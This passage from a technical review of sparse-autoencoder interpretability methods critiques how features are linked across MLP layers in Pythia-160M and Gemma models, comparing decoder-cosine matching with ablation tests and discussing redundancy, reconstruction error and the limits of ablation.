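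They ran 20 million tokens through the model. To measure what the MLP did to each target feature, they encoded the layer-8 residual stream twice, with and without the MLP's output, and took the difference Δt. On each token they kept the triples with the largest values of

|s · u · Δt|

where s and u stand for the two features' activations. This left about 199 million candidates. They then computed the interaction score described earlier, which is high when t depends on s and u together. Filters for frequency and further pruning reduced the list to 262,735 triples.

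Finally, they tested the triples by ablation on 4 million tokens. Wherever s and u were both active, they subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the resulting residual stream, and measured the change in the target:

A = (mean of t before ablation − mean of t after ablation) / sd(t)

Both means are over the tokens where s and u are active. Dividing by the target's standard deviation keeps features with large activations from dominating. An effect counts as strong if |A| is at least 2.

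They repeated the procedure for layers 21 to 22 of Gemma 3 4B with public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 (14.5%) | 12,139 (40.5%) |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
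| Strong, with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder vector with those of the state and update features. Accepting only links where at least one cosine reaches 0.7 would miss 88 percent of the strong effects in Pythia. The share is lower in Gemma, but it covers only the top of the list.

In the same data, strong effects were much more common when the cosine was high. In Pythia, 3,211 triples had an update-target cosine of at least 0.7, and 70.2 percent of them had strong effects, nearly five times the overall rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the share was still 66.2 percent. Droste and colleagues suggest that in these cases the MLP writes the target feature directly.

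A low update-target cosine is much less informative than a high one. Among the triples with a cosine below 0.7, 13.8 percent had strong effects, compared with 14.5 percent of all triples. These low-cosine triples make up nearly 99 percent of the list, so they account for most strong effects even though each one is less likely to have a strong effect than a high-cosine triple.

Ranking by cosine can work better than a fixed threshold. In Gemma, the 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosines included 68.2 percent of the strong effects that Droste and colleagues found. The 30,000 with the highest state-target cosines included only 13.8 percent. If both lists came from all 231,198 filtered triples, 30,000 chosen at random would include about 13 percent, so the state-target ranking was barely better than chance.

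### What the 88 percent measures

The 88 percent figure covers only the selected triples, so it does not measure how often decoder cosine misses the same feature at the next layer. If the MLP leaves a target feature unchanged, Δt is zero and the triple is dropped at the first step. The interaction score then favours targets that depend on both s and u, so a target that s alone predicts scores low. The procedure therefore discards most features that simply persist, which are the ones for which decoder cosine should work best. Many of the remaining triples probably resemble "French" plus "cooking" giving "French recipes", where there is no reason to expect the target to point in the same direction as either source.

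The ablation also doesn't test the full triple, because it removes only the update feature u and uses the state feature s to choose the tokens. A test of the combination would remove u both where s is present and where s is absent, and compare the effects. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues ablated s and measured u. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9 percent showed a strong effect, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. This is good evidence that state features help determine what the MLP writes, though only for pairs that had already scored highly.

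No attention or MLP block lies between the update feature and the target. The MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream that the target's encoder reads, so removing the update feature changes the target's score by exactly

−z_u (e_t · v_u)

where z_u is the update feature's activation. The strong effects at low cosine therefore can't come from hidden computation between the two features. They must come from the differences between the target's encoder and decoder vectors, from large update activations, from the TopK rule, or from a lenient definition of "strong".

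The definition seems lenient for rare features. With 100 of 33,024 features active on each token, an average feature is active on about 0.3 percent of tokens. If its activation is always 5 when it is active, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.27, so two standard deviations are 0.55, or 11 percent of its normal activation. An update feature with an activation of 3 and a write-to-read product of 0.2 would lower the target's activation by 0.6 and count as strong. A target active on half of all tokens would have to switch off completely for the effect to count as strong. A ranking by z_u (e_t · v_u) would be a fairer baseline for the atlas of triples than decoder cosine, because it uses the correct vector for reading and accounts for the size of the update.

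The criterion also doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. If removing u raises t, which means u was suppressing t, the triple still counts as strong. Its update-target cosine may well be negative, in which case a rule that selects high positive cosines would miss it.

The 38,125 strong triples are also not independent. One update feature can affect one target on tokens with 50 different state features, which gives 50 triples with the same update-target cosine and similar ablation effects. The filtered list averages about eight triples per feature in the target SAE. Counting each update-target pair once could raise or lower the 88 percent figure.

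The Pythia figure comes from one pair of layers in a small model, with one set of SAEs. Droste and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on the model's size, the layers, the SAE design and the pruning settings. The lower shares in Gemma don't show which of these matters, because the Gemma run differs from the Pythia run in all four and tests only the top of the ranking. It is safer to generalize that a high cosine between an update and a target makes a direct effect likely, while a low cosine does little to rule one out.

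### Where ablation misleads

Ablation is stronger evidence of influence than any similarity score, but subtracting zᵢvᵢ removes only the part of a concept that the SAE assigns to feature i. The rest may be in other features or in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Removing the French feature may therefore leave enough information about French in the residual stream to keep the later feature active.

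Reconstruction error causes a different problem when researchers replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction before cutting links, as Fillingham and colleagues do. The output then changes because of both the cuts and the reconstruction error. At the MLP in layer 2 of their small model, the Jacobian SAEs with the strongest penalty scored 2.6 times worse than TopK SAEs when measured against the original model. When measured against the model already running on reconstructions, the same SAEs scored more than ten times better. The second comparison isolates the effect of cutting links, but only in a model that the SAEs have already altered.

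When one feature is removed, others can make up for it. In Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues removed earlier features that they had matched to a target feature by cosine similarity. Removing one lowered the target's activation less if others were also active, and they usually had to remove all of them to switch the target off. Many targets stayed active even then, which suggests that they had causes cosine matching had missed. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a feature contributes nothing.

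The amount of redundancy a researcher finds can depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies features that each respond to one word and its variants, which gives a clear output to check. In 178 of 208 single-layer tests, ablating these features lowered the model's score for the word more than ablating control features did. Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure the word's rank at the same layer before and after the ablation. They counted a feature as redundant if the rank stayed within about twice its original value.

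| Model | SAEs | Redundant features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 68% |

Cho and colleagues attribute the high Llama Scope figures to other features that compensate for the missing one. They take this reading before any later block runs, so the compensation can't be a response by the model, and the information must already have been elsewhere in the stream. The Llama Scope figures also come from different models than the Gemma Scope ones, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison is cleaner in Gemma 3 1B, where two kinds of SAE on the same model gave 91 and 68 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, though, the two kinds hardly differed.

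To test whether an early feature produces a particular later one, a researcher should measure the later feature directly, because an early feature can drive many later features and still seem unimportant at the output. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers changed the output score 13 to 30 times as much as ablations in the first quarter. But the early ablations caused about 7 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as the late ones did, partly because more layers follow them.

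Ablation can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. In the earlier example, the months lie on a circle, which an SAE covers with features at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A month at 45 degrees lies at (0.71, 0.71) and activates the first two features. Ablating the first leaves (0, 0.71), a point inside the circle where no month lies. The later layers' response to that point may reveal little about how they handle real months. Zero is a normal activation for any single feature, since most features are off on most tokens, but the combination of activations left after the ablation is unnatural.

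Removing only part of an earlier feature's contribution keeps the activations closer to normal, but it may not be enough to switch off a later feature, so the test could miss a real dependence. Removing a quarter, then half, then all of the contribution would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly.

One control for general damage is to subtract an unrelated active feature's contribution, scaled to the same length, and measure how much the later feature changes. Adding the earlier feature on text where it is absent tests whether it is sufficient to produce the later one in that context, even when redundancy can mask its role under ablation. Li found that ablating a feature's match from another training run often changes the output differently, so a link that matters to a conclusion should also hold with SAEs from a second seed.
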